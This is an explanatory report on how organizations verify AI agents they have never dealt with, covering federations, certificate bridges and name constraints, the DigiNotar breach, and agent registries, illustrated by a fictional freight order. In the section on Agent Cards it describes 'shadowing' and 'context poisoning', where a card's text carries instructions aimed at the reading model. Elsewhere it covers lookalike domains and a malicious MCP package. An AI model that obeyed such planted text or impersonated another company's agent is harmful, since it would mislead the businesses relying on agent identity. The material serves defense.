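Research federations are moving cautiously toward OpenID Federation. A 2025 working-group note from REFEDS gives several reasons to look beyond SAML, including that SAML no longer has formal governance and that digital wallets depend heavily on OpenID protocols. eduGAIN started a pilot in July 2025. By the end of the year, 12 of its federations, including InCommon, were taking part, and six had registered their own trust anchors. Internet2 reported in September 2026 that a working group had spent two years on the question and recommended that InCommon keep investing in OpenID Federation.

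Jisc, which runs the UK's research federation, has pointed out that a member may belong to several federations with different policies and possibly different levels of assurance. The new format doesn't settle how to handle this. If Alder belonged to both a strict freight federation and a lax one, Cedar might be able to build a valid chain through either. Cedar should choose its trust anchors with this in mind, because adding the lax federation's anchor would lower its standard for every member of both.

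Identity federations for agents are mostly still proposals. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* argues that manually managed access lists and unsigned credentials fail when agents work across organizations, and it asks for a "trust fabric" to verify credentials automatically. The document describes a need but doesn't show that a federation of agents works.

SecureAuth, an identity vendor, sketches how an agent service could join a federation as an ordinary member. An authorization server could check an unfamiliar agent's trust chain and register the agent without manual setup. This would be safer than the open registration that caused many failures in the measured MCP servers, because a known authority would have vouched for the agent. But if the authority's rules cover only the company's identity, it might vouch for a badly built agent.

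### Federation between two business partners

Companies that work together often do without a shared operator. Alder's staff sign in to Birch's portal with their Alder accounts because an administrator at Birch has decided to accept those accounts. Microsoft Entra, a common identity service for businesses, calls each customer's directory a tenant. Birch's administrator can use Entra's cross-tenant access settings to choose which outside tenants to accept, which of their users may enter, and which applications those users may open.

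Birch also chooses which of Alder's claims to believe. When Maya has already used a second login factor at Alder, Birch can accept Alder's record of that or make her do it again. It can make a different choice for a partner with weaker security. Alder can set which outside organizations its staff may visit, but it can't make Birch accept a claim.

This suits Alder and Birch better than a large federation would. They have a contract and know whom to call, and Birch can limit Alder's buyers to the booking application without waiting for an industry body to agree on a label. Each new partner adds work, though. Default settings for unknown tenants reduce that work, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to send out trucks.

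### What carries over to agents

If Alder and Cedar joined the same federation, Cedar could find Alder's keys and verify that they belong to Alder. It could also register Alder's agent automatically, reach Alder's security team after an incident, and stop accepting Alder once Alder's membership ended. One organization may have several entries, so Alder could register its purchasing agent separately. Cedar could then block that agent without blocking the rest of Alder's software. The federation might also define common terms for bookings, as the research federations did for user attributes.

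A federation can establish identity more easily than authority. The physicist is at her keyboard when she logs in, and her university vouches for her directly to one service. Maya may be asleep when Birch's agent calls Cedar, and neither Alder's membership nor a login record shows that she approved this truck. South also treats trust between domains and delegation through networks of agents as separate problems.

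Research federations do have intermediaries, and services that use them depend on the last issuer in the same way. MyAccessID's software combines attributes from a user's university and other sources, then gives each connected service one lasting identifier and a standardized set of attributes. Each service has to trust MyAccessID to pass on accurately what the university reported. It is easier to trust a research network that gains nothing by altering the data than a broker that may want to hide a price limit.

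Membership also provides little evidence of how an organization behaves. Hedberg and colleagues write that confidence built on past performance or security practices is largely beyond the scope of their specification. Similarly, an entry in an agent directory helps Cedar find an agent but doesn't show what anybody authorized it to do.

Joining also reduces privacy. Each intermediate authority must provide a list of the members directly below it, so a competitor might learn that Alder belongs to the shippers' association. The list doesn't reveal which carriers Alder uses. If the trust chain is attached to an order, Cedar doesn't have to send the association a request when it checks that order.

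The freight companies would still have to find an operator they all accept. The operator would need staff to check new members and remove those that leave, and a trade body that depends on membership fees might be reluctant to turn applicants away. The membership agreement would also have to specify who pays when the operator enrolls an impostor.

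## Limiting certificate trust between organizations

Many companies already run a certificate authority, a system that signs certificates for their staff, servers and programs. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name. If Cedar and Alder each run an authority, they can link the two without joining a federation, but Cedar then needs a way to accept certificates from Alder's authority only if they are for Alder's names.

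### Certificate paths and bridges

Suppose Alder's authority has signed a certificate for agent.alder.example, and Cedar's systems trust only Cedar's own authority. Cedar's systems can accept the agent's certificate if they find a path to it, which is a series of certificates that starts with one signed by Cedar's authority and ends with the agent's. Each certificate in the path contains the key that verifies the signature on the next.

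*RFC 5280* (Cooper et al., 2008) sets out the rules for checking a path of X.509 certificates, the kind web browsers use. Software checks every signature and expiry date, looks for revocations, and confirms that each issuer was allowed to issue certificates. Without that last check, Alder's agent could use its own certificate to sign certificates for others.

In cross-certification, one authority signs another authority's key. If Cedar's authority signs the key of Alder's authority, Cedar's systems can build a path to anything Alder's authority signs. The link works in only one direction unless Alder's authority also signs the key of Cedar's authority. Alder's authority keeps its own rules and doesn't become a branch of Cedar's.

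A bridge authority cross-certifies with many other authorities so that they don't have to cross-certify with each other. Cedar signs the bridge's key, and the bridge signs Alder's. Cedar's systems still use Cedar's own key as their root, not the bridge's, and Cedar can leave by revoking one certificate.

Without limits, Cedar's one signature also lets in every authority that the bridge has signed, and every authority that those have signed in turn.

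### The US Federal Bridge

The Federal PKI (public key infrastructure) is the US government's network of certificate authorities (CAs). The Federal Common Policy CA is its central root, and agencies' systems build certificate paths from it. This root signs the key of the Federal Bridge, which connects it to CAs that follow comparable but different rules. This lets an agency check a signature or login from a contractor whose employer uses a CA the agency doesn't run.

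*Federal Bridge CA G5 Migration*, a notice from the General Services Administration, lists 11 authorities due to receive certificates from the Federal Bridge. They include the Defense Department, the Patent and Trademark Office, and companies such as DigiCert, Entrust and IdenTrust. Three of the 11 (CertiPath, STRAC and TSCP) are themselves bridges, so a certificate path from the federal root to a contractor's employee may cross two bridges. The Federal Bridge also signs the federal root's key so that a few outside partners can build paths from their own roots to federal certificates.

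The Federal PKI Policy Authority's *FBCA Cross-Certification Evaluation Framework* (2007) calls cross-certification with the bridge a complex undertaking. It covers the preconditions, the application, how a member keeps its status, and how the relationship can end. According to *Federal PKI Governance and Compliance Audit Information*, every member's issuing rules must correspond to the bridge's, and independent auditors check compliance each year.

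The bridge is also replacing its key this year. Under the August 2026 plan, the new bridge authority, G5, would issue all 11 certificates by 4 September, and the old one, G4, would revoke its own by 27 November. Both sets are valid in between, so an agency's software can find two paths to the same contractor.

Software builds a trust path from whatever certificates it can find, without anyone at the agency choosing the path. To prevent "unintended path building", the notice recommends that agencies add the old bridge certificate, and the certificates pointing back to the federal root, to their systems' list of untrusted certificates. The Federal PKI Policy Authority had already adopted a rule in 2017 that each cross-certified authority should have a single trust path to the bridge.

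The government tracks these links in a published graph, described in *FPKI Ecosystem Changes*. The software that builds the graph starts at the federal root and follows the web addresses in each certificate, which lead to the certificate's issuer and to the authorities its holder has signed. A carrier joining a freight bridge would want a similar graph before signing anything.

### Limits an authority can set

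An authority can write limits into the certificate it signs for another authority. They apply to every certificate further along the path, and a later authority can tighten them but not loosen them. Cooper et al. define these:

- Name constraints list the names that later certificates may or may not contain. If the permitted web name is alder.example, then agent.alder.example and eu.agent.alder.example pass, but alder-foods.example fails. An excluded name fails even if it also appears on the permitted list. When two authorities on a path each set a permitted list, a name has to satisfy both.
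- A path length, as in OpenID Federation, is the number of further authorities that may follow.
- Certificate policies are identifiers for sets of issuing rules. One policy might require an in-person identity check and a key stored on a smart card, while another might require only a working email address.
- Policy mapping is a declaration that another authority's policy is equivalent to the issuer's own. It lets Cedar's software recognize a policy number that only Alder uses.

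Three switches control how strictly software applies the policies. One requires every path to have an acceptable policy, another forbids further mapping, and the third turns off "anyPolicy", a wildcard that matches every policy. Each switch has a number that sets how many more certificates may appear before it takes effect.

Cedar has good reason to limit mapping, because a chain of mappings could lead it to accept identity checks that it would reject if it reviewed them directly. For example, Cedar may consider the bridge's checks nearly as good as its own, the bridge may consider Alder's nearly as good as the bridge's, and Alder may then map its policy to a contractor's.

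Policies are also the hardest of these limits for software to process. The original checking procedure built a tree of matching policies that could grow exponentially, so an attacker could overload a server with a specially designed certificate path. *Updates to X.509 Policy Validation* (Benjamin, 2024) replaced it with a more efficient procedure that gives the same results.

### A bridge between Cedar and Alder

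Suppose the freight industry sets up a bridge, and Cedar wants to use it only for Alder. The authorities sign these certificates:

| Issuer and subject | Permitted names | Authorities that may follow | Policy mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar signs the bridge's key | alder.example | 1 | Cedar's "verified" = the bridge's "verified" |
| The bridge signs Alder's key | alder.example | No limit of its own | The bridge's "verified" = Alder's "approved" |
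| The bridge signs Birch's key | birch.example | No limit of its own | The bridge's "verified" = Birch's "standard" |

In its certificate for the bridge, Cedar also requires an acceptable policy on every path and sets the mapping switch to one. That setting lets the bridge map policies in the certificates it signs but prevents any authority after it from doing so. If Cedar had set the switch to zero, the bridge couldn't have connected Cedar's policy to Alder's, and every path would fail.

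Cedar's software now handles five certificates as follows. Each path starts with Cedar's certificate for the bridge.

| Rest of the path | Result |
|---|---|
| Alder, then agent.alder.example under "approved" | Valid |
| Alder, then agent.dorval.example under "approved" | Fails on name: outside alder.example |
| Alder, then Alder's contractor, then agent.alder.example under "approved" | Fails on length: two authorities follow the bridge and Cedar allows one |
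| Alder, then agent.alder.example under "test" | Fails on policy: nobody mapped "test" to a policy Cedar accepts |
| Birch, then agent.alder.example under "standard" | Fails on name: the bridge limits Birch to birch.example |

If Cedar raised the length limit to two, Alder's contractor could sign certificates for Alder's agents. The contractor would have to issue them under Alder's "approved" policy, because Cedar's switch would still block a mapping to one of the contractor's own policies.

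The result in the last row depends on the name limit the bridge put in Birch's certificate. Cedar's own constraint allows names under alder.example, so it wouldn't stop Birch's authority from signing for agent.alder.example. Without the bridge's limit, Birch could have created a false Alder agent and Cedar would have accepted it. Cedar therefore has to either know what the bridge writes into every member's certificate, including those of companies whose names it doesn't want to accept, or skip the bridge and sign Alder's key directly.

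The permitted list also has a gap, because it restricts only the kinds of names it mentions. Go, a programming language with its own certificate software, has a test in which an authority limited to web names under example.com signs a certificate for a numeric internet address. The test passes only if the software accepts the certificate. By the same rule, if Cedar limits only web names, Alder's authority could still vouch for an email address at Birch. Cedar should add matching limits for email addresses and for the web-style identifiers some programs use, and exclude numeric addresses altogether.

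Where Cedar writes the limits also matters. If Cedar installed Alder's root certificate as another trust anchor, the standard procedure would take the name and key from it but wouldn't have to apply any limits in the certificate. Cedar would then have to configure the permitted names in its own software.

### Cross-signatures that reached too far

The Federal Bridge became part of the public web's trust system by accident. Browsers come with a list of root authorities whose certificates they accept for websites. The US government had applied to join Mozilla's list without success, but Symantec, whose roots were on that list, had cross-certified with the Federal Bridge.

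According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, which documents Symantec's confirmed failings, the company regularly had a valid certificate for the bridge between 2009 and July 2016. As far as Mozilla's reviewer could tell, this made every certificate in the Federal PKI publicly trusted. For part of that time, the network included unaudited authorities. IdenTrust, another authority on Mozilla's list, had also signed the bridge's key several times since January 2011.

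Symantec seems not to have realized that browsers would accept these certificates until Eric Mill, who worked elsewhere in the federal government, pointed it out in about February 2016. IdenTrust revoked its cross-signature about a week after Mozilla notified it, and Symantec let its own expire that summer. Mozilla's entry doesn't report any attack that used the exposure.

Symantec blamed the browsers, which didn't process the certificate policies that the Federal PKI relied on to limit trust. A system that checked policies might have rejected a path that a browser accepted. This gives Cedar a reason to include name and path-length limits even when policies seem to cover the same risk, and to find out which of the three its software checks.

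The people who tracked such links did not all agree on what counted as one. In a June 2016 discussion of undisclosed authorities (Bowen and Stradling, 2016), Peter Bowen thought a certificate that an authority had signed for itself clearly didn't lead back to one of Mozilla's roots. Rob Stradling replied that it did if one of those roots had cross-certified the same name and key. On Stradling's view, an authority that looks like an independent root in its own records can still be part of somebody else's network.

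An authority can also deliberately give another company too much power to issue certificates. Symantec gave the bank UniCredit an unconstrained authority certificate. UniCredit repeatedly issued certificates that broke the industry's rules and never produced an adequate audit. Symantec told UniCredit to stop, then revoked its authority after it issued another certificate in October 2016. The UniCredit and Federal Bridge cases were two of many on Mozilla's list. Browser makers eventually agreed to withdraw trust from Symantec's roots in stages, and Mozilla scheduled the last stage for October 2018.

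### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that served notaries and government bodies and also sold website certificates. Its 2011 breach shows what an attacker can do with an authority that browsers accept for any domain name. *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructs the events.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
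|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder enters DigiNotar's outer network |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network with the certificate servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| 19 July | A routine test exposes false certificates, and DigiNotar revokes the ones it finds |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts a warning from his browser about a false Google certificate |
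| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes that certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust, and most browser makers that haven't yet done so follow |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

The investigators identified 531 false certificates and said that their list was incomplete. Attackers used at least one of them, which covered all names directly under google.com, to intercept traffic between Google and its users. The investigators counted 298,140 internet addresses from which DigiNotar's server had received requests to check whether that certificate was valid, and 95% of them were in Iran. They treat the count as a very rough estimate of the number of victims, since several people can share an address and one person can use several.

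DigiNotar couldn't revoke fraudulent certificates it didn't know about. The intruder had taken over all eight of its certificate servers, which also stored most of the logs, and had tampered with the records. Nobody could show which certificates were genuine, so the browser makers had to reject all of them. *Operation Black Tulip*, a summary by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticizes DigiNotar for not immediately reporting the attack to its customers or the authorities.

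If browser makers had accepted DigiNotar's certificates only for addresses ending in .nl, browsers that enforced this limit would have rejected the false Google certificate even if nobody had detected the break-in. The intruder couldn't have removed the limit, because it would have been outside DigiNotar's servers. Websites with .nl addresses would still have been at risk, though, and DigiNotar's customers with .com addresses would have needed another certificate authority.

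Chrome warned the Gmail user because it ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own names, and the false certificate failed it. Cedar could add a similar check for a few important partners by storing which authority may sign certificates for each partner's names.

### How reliably software enforces the limits

Netflix engineers wanted to create an internal certificate authority that nobody could abuse to impersonate outside websites. They built BetterTLS to test whether browsers and other programs would respect the authority's name limits. The tests put a matching name, a wrong name or no name in each field that programs use to identify a server, and combine these with lists of permitted and excluded domain names and IP addresses.

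In the early tests, some programs checked names in the modern field but not in the older "common name" field, even though they accepted names from both. An attacker could get around the limit by putting the forbidden name in the older field. Other programs accepted a certificate with two names when only one was on the excluded list, although the rules require them to reject it.

Results from December 2021 showed that at least one of these problems persisted. A version of curl, a widely used program for fetching web data, let a numeric address in the common name bypass the limits. Several other programs rejected valid certificates, but BetterTLS describes those rejections as reasonable because they are unlikely to cause trouble in practice.

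Go did much better, passing every test when its developers added the suite to their own *crypto/tls* tests. They added it mainly to catch future mistakes.

Newer tests still find differences, often in unusual cases:

- A list of known test failures in Mozilla's code collection says that Botan, a cryptography library, doesn't implement name limits for IPv6, the newer kind of numeric address.
- Go accepts some certificates with extreme numbers of name limits that a shared test suite, x509-limbo, expects software to reject. They comply with the standard, but checking them can take other programs so long that those programs set a cap.
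- Python's cryptography library refuses an authority's certificate at the end of a path, where a server's or a person's normally goes. A comment in its test file, *test_limbo.py*, notes that Go and OpenSSL accept it.

These tests mostly concern servers, but similar mistakes affect programs that identify themselves with certificates. *Name Constraints validation*, ftweedal's report to Mozilla, describes a client program named "IPA RA". Its certificate contained no web name, but its issuer was limited in which web names it could certify. Mozilla's software treated "IPA RA" as a web name, even though web names can't contain spaces, and rejected the certificate. An AI agent's certificate with the name "Alder Purchasing" could be rejected for the same reason.

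Programs also differ in how they find a path. Suppose the bridge has signed Alder's key twice, once with the right name limit and once with an outdated one. Go can skip the certificate with the outdated limit and use the other. According to a comment in the same tests, OpenSSL, which a lot of server software uses, doesn't consider name limits when it builds a path. It might therefore choose the wrong certificate and reject a legitimate agent.

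Cedar can avoid many of these differences by running the tests on the software it uses and by refusing certificates that put a name only in the old field, but it can't easily test the software of every other company on the bridge.

### Certificates for agents

SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, offers a simpler way to limit names. It gives each program an identifier such as spiffe://alder.example/purchasing-agent, usually in a short-lived X.509 certificate. In SPIFFE federation, Alder publishes its authority's current keys at a web address. Cedar fetches them and uses them only for identifiers that begin with spiffe://alder.example. Because this limit comes from how Cedar stores the keys, it doesn't depend on a constraint that some software might process incorrectly.

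SPIFFE federation also doesn't pass trust along. If Alder exchanges keys with Birch, and Birch exchanges keys with Cedar, Cedar still can't verify Alder's agent. This prevents accidents like the one with the Federal Bridge, but Cedar has to set up each shipper separately, as it did before it considered a bridge.

The NCCoE's February 2026 concept paper lists SPIFFE among the standards under consideration for identifying agents. But the project focuses on agents inside enterprises, so it may not show whether two companies can use SPIFFE federation for an order like Maya's.

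With either method, Cedar can use a valid certificate to identify which company vouches for an agent's name. Alder might run one agent that buys freight and another that only tracks deliveries. Their certificates could have the same issuer, policy and expiry date, and both would pass every check in the bridge example. OpenID Federation's similar constraints wouldn't distinguish them either. Cedar would still need its own rule to let the purchasing agent book a truck and refuse the tracking agent.

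## Using agent registries and directories to identify strangers

Suppose Alder skips the broker this time, and its purchasing agent asks Cedar directly for a truck. Cedar has never dealt with Alder, and the two companies share no federation or certificate bridge, so Cedar has nothing installed that identifies Alder's keys. It would have the same problem if Birch forwarded an order that Alder had signed.

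Alder's agent can put a web address in its request, and Cedar's software can quickly download a public key from that address. But a thief could register alder-foods.example, get an ordinary web certificate for it, publish a key there and sign a request with that key. Cedar's software would find nothing wrong, because the key would belong to whoever runs alder-foods.example. Cedar would still not know whether that was the real Alder Foods.

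Somebody has to check that the address belongs to the real company, and many registries don't do that part.

### What a signed Agent Card proves

If Alder also runs an agent that receives calls, that agent has an Agent Card, which Alder may have signed. Under the A2A Protocol, Cedar's software verifies the signature as follows:

1. It takes the signature out of the card.
2. It removes fields that hold only default values and puts the rest into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces. Both sides then work from exactly the same text.
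3. It reads the key's ID from the signature's header. It looks for that key in a store it already trusts, or at a web address that the header may contain.
4. It checks the signature against the standard form.

The third step determines what a valid signature proves. If Cedar already has Alder's key, the signature shows that Alder wrote this card and that nobody has changed it. If Cedar gets the key from the address in the header, the signature doesn't prove that Alder wrote the card, because a forger could have pointed that address at their own keys. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), signing secures a card's integrity but does not establish its identity.

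Ghumare describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks named. In "shadowing", an attacker copies a trusted company's card and changes only the address where the agent receives calls. The attacker can re-sign the copy, so Cedar has to compare the signing key with one it knows. In "context poisoning", the card's descriptions contain instructions meant for the language model that reads them. Attackers can sign their own cards, so Cedar's agent should treat the text as untrusted even when the signature is valid.

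Many cards may go unchecked. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

A card describes only an agent that receives calls, so Cedar could use Alder's card to call Alder back, much as a bank customer might hang up on a suspicious caller and dial the number on their bank card. If the agent at Alder's known address has no record of the order, Cedar shouldn't send the truck.

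### A client ID that is also a web address

OAuth has a method designed for callers. Normally somebody has to register each of Alder's agents at each partner, exchange a secret and replace it from time to time, as AGNTCY points out. Parecki and Smith (2026), in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, let a program use a web address as its client ID instead. A file at that address describes the program. Alder's might look like this:

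```
{
  "client_id": "https://alder.example/agents/purchasing.json",
  "client_name": "Alder Foods purchasing agent",
  "grant_types": ["client_credentials"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_methods_supported": ["private_key_jwt"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://alder.example/agents/keys.json"
}
```

When the agent asks for an access token, Cedar's authorization server downloads the file and checks that the client ID in it exactly matches the file's address. The server must not follow redirects automatically. It then fetches Alder's public keys from the second address in the file, and the agent signs a short statement with the matching private key. Cedar now knows that the caller holds a key that somebody in control of alder.example published.

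This proof depends on the "private_key_jwt" line. If the file lists no authentication method, Cedar's server must treat the method as "none", and any program can present Alder's address as its client ID. The sample file in Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets the method to "none" and sends the user back to a program on their own computer. That may suit a desktop application with a person logging in. The draft also lets Cedar require a key, and Cedar should do so for an agent that orders trucks unattended.

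The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends these files for clients and servers with no earlier relationship, but gives priority to existing registrations. In the MCP proposal for these files, trust "flows from the client's domain, not prior registration". A domain costs a few euros a year, so this provides little initial trust.

Parecki and Smith leave Cedar to decide which domains to trust. It could show extra warnings for recently registered domains or keep a list of known ones. They expect many enterprises to approve particular client addresses in advance, and this seems the best choice for Cedar. A Cedar employee checks once that alder.example belongs to Alder Foods, and Alder can later change its keys without sending Cedar new ones.

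Other ways of publishing a key have the same limits. Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof* describes a method that uses a key published in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domains, to prove that an agent's address holds the matching private key. Agent Community warns that the method does not authenticate a user or authorize an action.

### Four ways to introduce an unknown client

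Diaconu and colleagues compare four ways for Cedar's authorization server to learn about Alder's agent:

- Dynamic client registration: the agent sends its details to Cedar's server, which gives it an ID.
- SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management): Alder's systems create and update an account for the agent in Cedar's systems. Two proposals would extend this standard to agents.
- Client metadata: Cedar's server downloads the file at the agent's web address.
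- Client metadata with a credential: the file also contains a verifiable credential describing the agent and its permissions. This is the approach that Diaconu and colleagues propose.

They rate each approach against six requirements.

| Requirement | Dynamic registration | SCIM | Client metadata | Metadata with a credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can join and get an identity automatically | Met | Partly | Met | Met |
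| Works across domains | Partly | Partly | Met | Met |
| Organizations can define their own claims | Not met | Met | Not met | Met |
| Authorization information can change or end | Not met | Partly | Met | Met |
| Security and privacy | Not met | Partly | Partly | Met |
| Compliance and auditing | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Diaconu and colleagues say dynamic registration fails the fourth requirement because it doesn't support updates or deletion. A companion specification, RFC 7592, defines both, though servers don't have to support it. Client metadata passes the same requirement even though, according to the table's notes, it has no mechanism for revocation or expiry.

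The main criticism of SCIM is that it is slow. In the example given, Microsoft's Azure synchronizes accounts every 20 to 40 minutes, so an agent that Alder switched off at noon might still have an account at Cedar at 12:40. SCIM also requires staff at both companies to set up a connection first, so it is poorly suited to identifying strangers.

A plain metadata file is public and has a fixed set of fields. If Alder wanted to show Cedar an audit certificate, it would have to use another channel or add a field that other servers might not understand. A credential can hold almost any claim, and Alder can show Cedar just the relevant part.

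The credential approach meets all six requirements, but the people who proposed it also did the rating. It also has a weakness that the table doesn't show. In the draft's diagram, Cedar's server gets both the credential and a set of keys from the agent's web address. If Cedar used those keys to verify the credential, the thief at alder-foods.example could supply a fake credential and the keys to verify it. The credential adds evidence of identity only if somebody other than the caller issued it and Cedar got the issuer's key from a source other than that address.

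This is why the draft's list of trusted issuers matters. Each entry should specify which credential types Cedar accepts from that issuer, which Cedar systems they give access to, and when the entry expires or needs review. Someone at Cedar still has to do the checking with any of the four approaches.

### What registries check

A registry could do that checking once for many companies. King and colleagues require registries to authenticate whoever adds or changes an entry. If Cedar relies on a registry for trust or routing, the entry must also support a verifiable link between the agent's address and its identity. Cedar should still treat the address as untrusted until it authenticates the agent itself.

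In AGNTCY's directory, participating organizations store descriptions of their agents on their own servers instead of in a central database, and a shared index points to them. A separate identity service gives each agent an ID, which it usually derives from the agent's registration in the company's own identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra. The agent also gets an Agent Badge, a signed credential that contains its description or its whole Agent Card. Other companies can look up the badge on a server called an Identity Node.

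A company can also use a self-issued identity, so the thief could have a badge too. AGNTCY says that verifying a badge establishes where it came from, and that trusting its issuer is a separate decision. Cedar would still have to find out whether the issuer is Alder Foods.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to a domain name. Narajala, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, define the current version in an Internet-Draft, and the domain registrar GoDaddy runs a registry based on ANS. According to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, registration works roughly like this:

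1. Alder submits the agent's details and requests two certificates.
2. Alder proves that it controls its domain. This is automatic for a domain at GoDaddy. Otherwise Alder has to place a value in its DNS records.
3. Alder receives a server certificate and an identity certificate. The identity certificate contains a name such as ans://v1.0.0.purchasing.alder.example.
4. Alder or GoDaddy adds records to DNS so that others can find the agent.
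5. The registry records the event in a log that it can add to but not rewrite, and the agent becomes active.

Unusually, the name includes a version number, and Alder has to register each new version of its software and get a new identity certificate for it. If Cedar approved version 1.0.0 in March, it can notice when version 2.0.0 calls in June and decide whether to test it first. But the number identifies only the version Alder registered, and Alder could be running something else.

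Narajala and colleagues define three levels of verification. Bronze relies on the certificates, Silver also compares them with a record in DNS, and Gold is the strictest. A public certificate authority issues the server certificate, so most software will accept it. A private authority issues the identity certificate, so Cedar would have to add that authority to its trust anchors.

The MCP Registry lists servers that offer tools. A publisher must prove control of a GitHub account or a domain, and the entry's name has to begin with that account or domain. The registry stores descriptions and links, and the programs are hosted on other sites. Its maintainers can remove spam, malicious code and impostors after someone reports them. The registry doesn't help Cedar much in this example, because it lists servers that agents call, and Alder's purchasing agent is the one making the call.

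Payment networks do list callers. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, a shopping agent signs its web requests to a merchant. The merchant gets the agent's public key from a directory and checks the signature. Visa decides which agents to approve. Mastercard also registers agents, for its Agent Pay program. A merchant that takes cards already has a relationship with the network through its bank, so it has some reason to trust the network's approval. Cedar would have no such reason if it sends invoices and gets paid by bank transfer.

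| Registry | Who runs it | Who can join | What it checks | Who signs | How an entry ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNTCY | Participating organizations | Companies with an identity provider or a self-issued identity | The agent's registration, if there is an outside provider | The badge's issuer | The issuer revokes the badge |
| GoDaddy's ANS registry | GoDaddy | Anyone who controls a domain | Control of the domain | A public and a private certificate authority | Revocation, recorded in the log |
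| MCP Registry | The MCP project's maintainers | Anyone with a GitHub account or a domain | Control of the account or domain | No separate signature on the entry | The publisher withdraws it or the maintainers remove it |
| Visa's agent directory | Visa | Agents that Visa approves | Visa's own admission rules | The agent, on each request | Visa withdraws its approval |

The first three are easy to join, which helps thieves as much as small shippers. Visa's approval is harder to get, but it is for agents that shop with cards.

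### Linking a key to a registered company

A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company or other organization. Banks use these codes to identify the parties to financial trades, and more than two million organizations have one. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system. The firms that issue the codes check each applicant against official sources such as a national business register. The codes are public, so anyone can quote Alder's code.

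The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, adds a signed credential that Alder can use to prove the code is its own. Cedar could follow the signatures from GLEIF to Alder's agent:

1. GLEIF authorizes a firm to issue vLEIs.
2. The firm checks Alder's LEI and the identity of the people who represent Alder. It then issues a credential tied to an identifier whose keys Alder controls.
3. Alder signs a statement that its purchasing agent's key may act for the company.

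Cedar would need only GLEIF as a trust anchor. It could look up the LEI, find Alder Foods' registered name and address, and compare that address with the pickup address in the order. A domain check leaves out this link to the registered company. The thief could register a lookalike domain for a few euros but couldn't get a vLEI for Alder Foods without deceiving the firm that issues it.

The third step needs a format that both companies understand, and neither an Agent Card nor a client metadata file has a standard field for it. The vLEI system has role credentials for people, so Alder could have one that identifies Maya as a buyer. Cedar would then know her job, but not whether she asked for this truck.

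A swindler could also set up a new company and get a genuine vLEI for it. Cedar would know the company's registered name but not whether it pays its bills. Companies have to renew their LEIs every year, so Cedar should check that Alder's hasn't lapsed. The method works only if Alder has a vLEI, and most companies don't even have an LEI.

For a single new customer, a phone call may be enough. An employee at Cedar can find Alder in the business register, get its phone number from a source other than the order, and ask someone there to confirm the domain and read out the key's fingerprint.

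### How a listing can mislead Cedar

A lookalike name can pass every domain check, because the owner of alder-foods.example can prove control of that domain as easily as Alder can prove control of alder.example. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a package that appeared to be a connector for the email service Postmark, was secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. Postmark had nothing to do with the package. The company name in a listing is whatever the applicant typed, so Cedar should compare the full domain, letter by letter, with the one in Alder's contract or the one that Alder confirmed by phone.

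An entry can also become outdated. Parecki and Smith warn that if Alder lets its domain expire, the next owner can take over its client identity. Cedar would then find a new key at the old address, just as it would if Alder had routinely replaced its keys. If Alder signs each new key with the old one, Cedar can tell the two cases apart, at least while the old key is secure. Without that signature, Cedar should stop the agent's bookings and ask a known contact.

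A failed download is less alarming. Cedar's server can keep using a valid saved copy for a limited time, so a short outage at Alder doesn't cancel Alder's access.

A break-in at the registry is worse, because every company that relies on it can receive the same false entry. DigiNotar's false certificates caused similarly widespread damage. Diaconu and colleagues describe attackers who change a registry's database or redirect an address in it, and note that most agent frameworks don't check, when an agent calls a tool, whether the tool has changed. They recommend putting a fingerprint of the tool's definition in a signed credential and regularly comparing registry entries with a known good copy. The credential's issuer has to be independent of the registry, or one break-in could compromise both.

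According to GoDaddy, ANS's log keeps each agent's registration, renewal and revocation history. The log helps Alder discover false entries only if someone at Alder watches it for agents the company didn't register. Even then, Cedar may accept a false agent before Alder notices.

An accurate entry can also mislead people who take it as an endorsement. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* describes its platform as a place to find "verified" agents and lets owners publish their own entries through an API. Every agent in the registry earns an "ANS-verified" badge, according to TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?*. The badge reflects a check of the domain, but a dispatcher at Cedar could easily think someone had checked Alder's honesty or credit. Cedar should write down which requests a listing in each registry is enough to allow. A listing in GoDaddy's registry, for instance,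 might be enough only for a price quote.

Finally, registries can disagree. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry, so Cedar may consult several and find Alder's agent active in one and removed from another, or listed with different keys. If Cedar accepted whichever entry passed, its check would be only as strict as the most lenient registry, as with overlapping federations. Cedar should decide in advance which source it uses for keys. If any registry has removed the agent, Cedar should stop and ask Alder. A faulty registry could then delay a legitimate truck, so somebody at Cedar needs the authority to override it.

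### Cedar's first order from Alder

Proof of a domain and a key is enough for a price quote. Before Cedar sends the first truck, an employee should confirm that the domain belongs to Alder Foods through a vLEI or a phone call. Cedar can then store the client address, the domain, the current key and a contact at Alder, and it doesn't need to repeat the check for the next booking unless these details change. But if the first order arrives on Wednesday night for a Thursday truck, Alder may have to wait until Cedar's office opens or find another carrier.

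This is still less work than installing keys for all 300 of Birch's clients, because Cedar only has to check companies that place or sign an order. Cedar also has to record what each company's agent may do. The client metadata file can list the scopes that Alder's agent wants, but Alder wrote that list in its own terms.

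## Translating permissions between organizations

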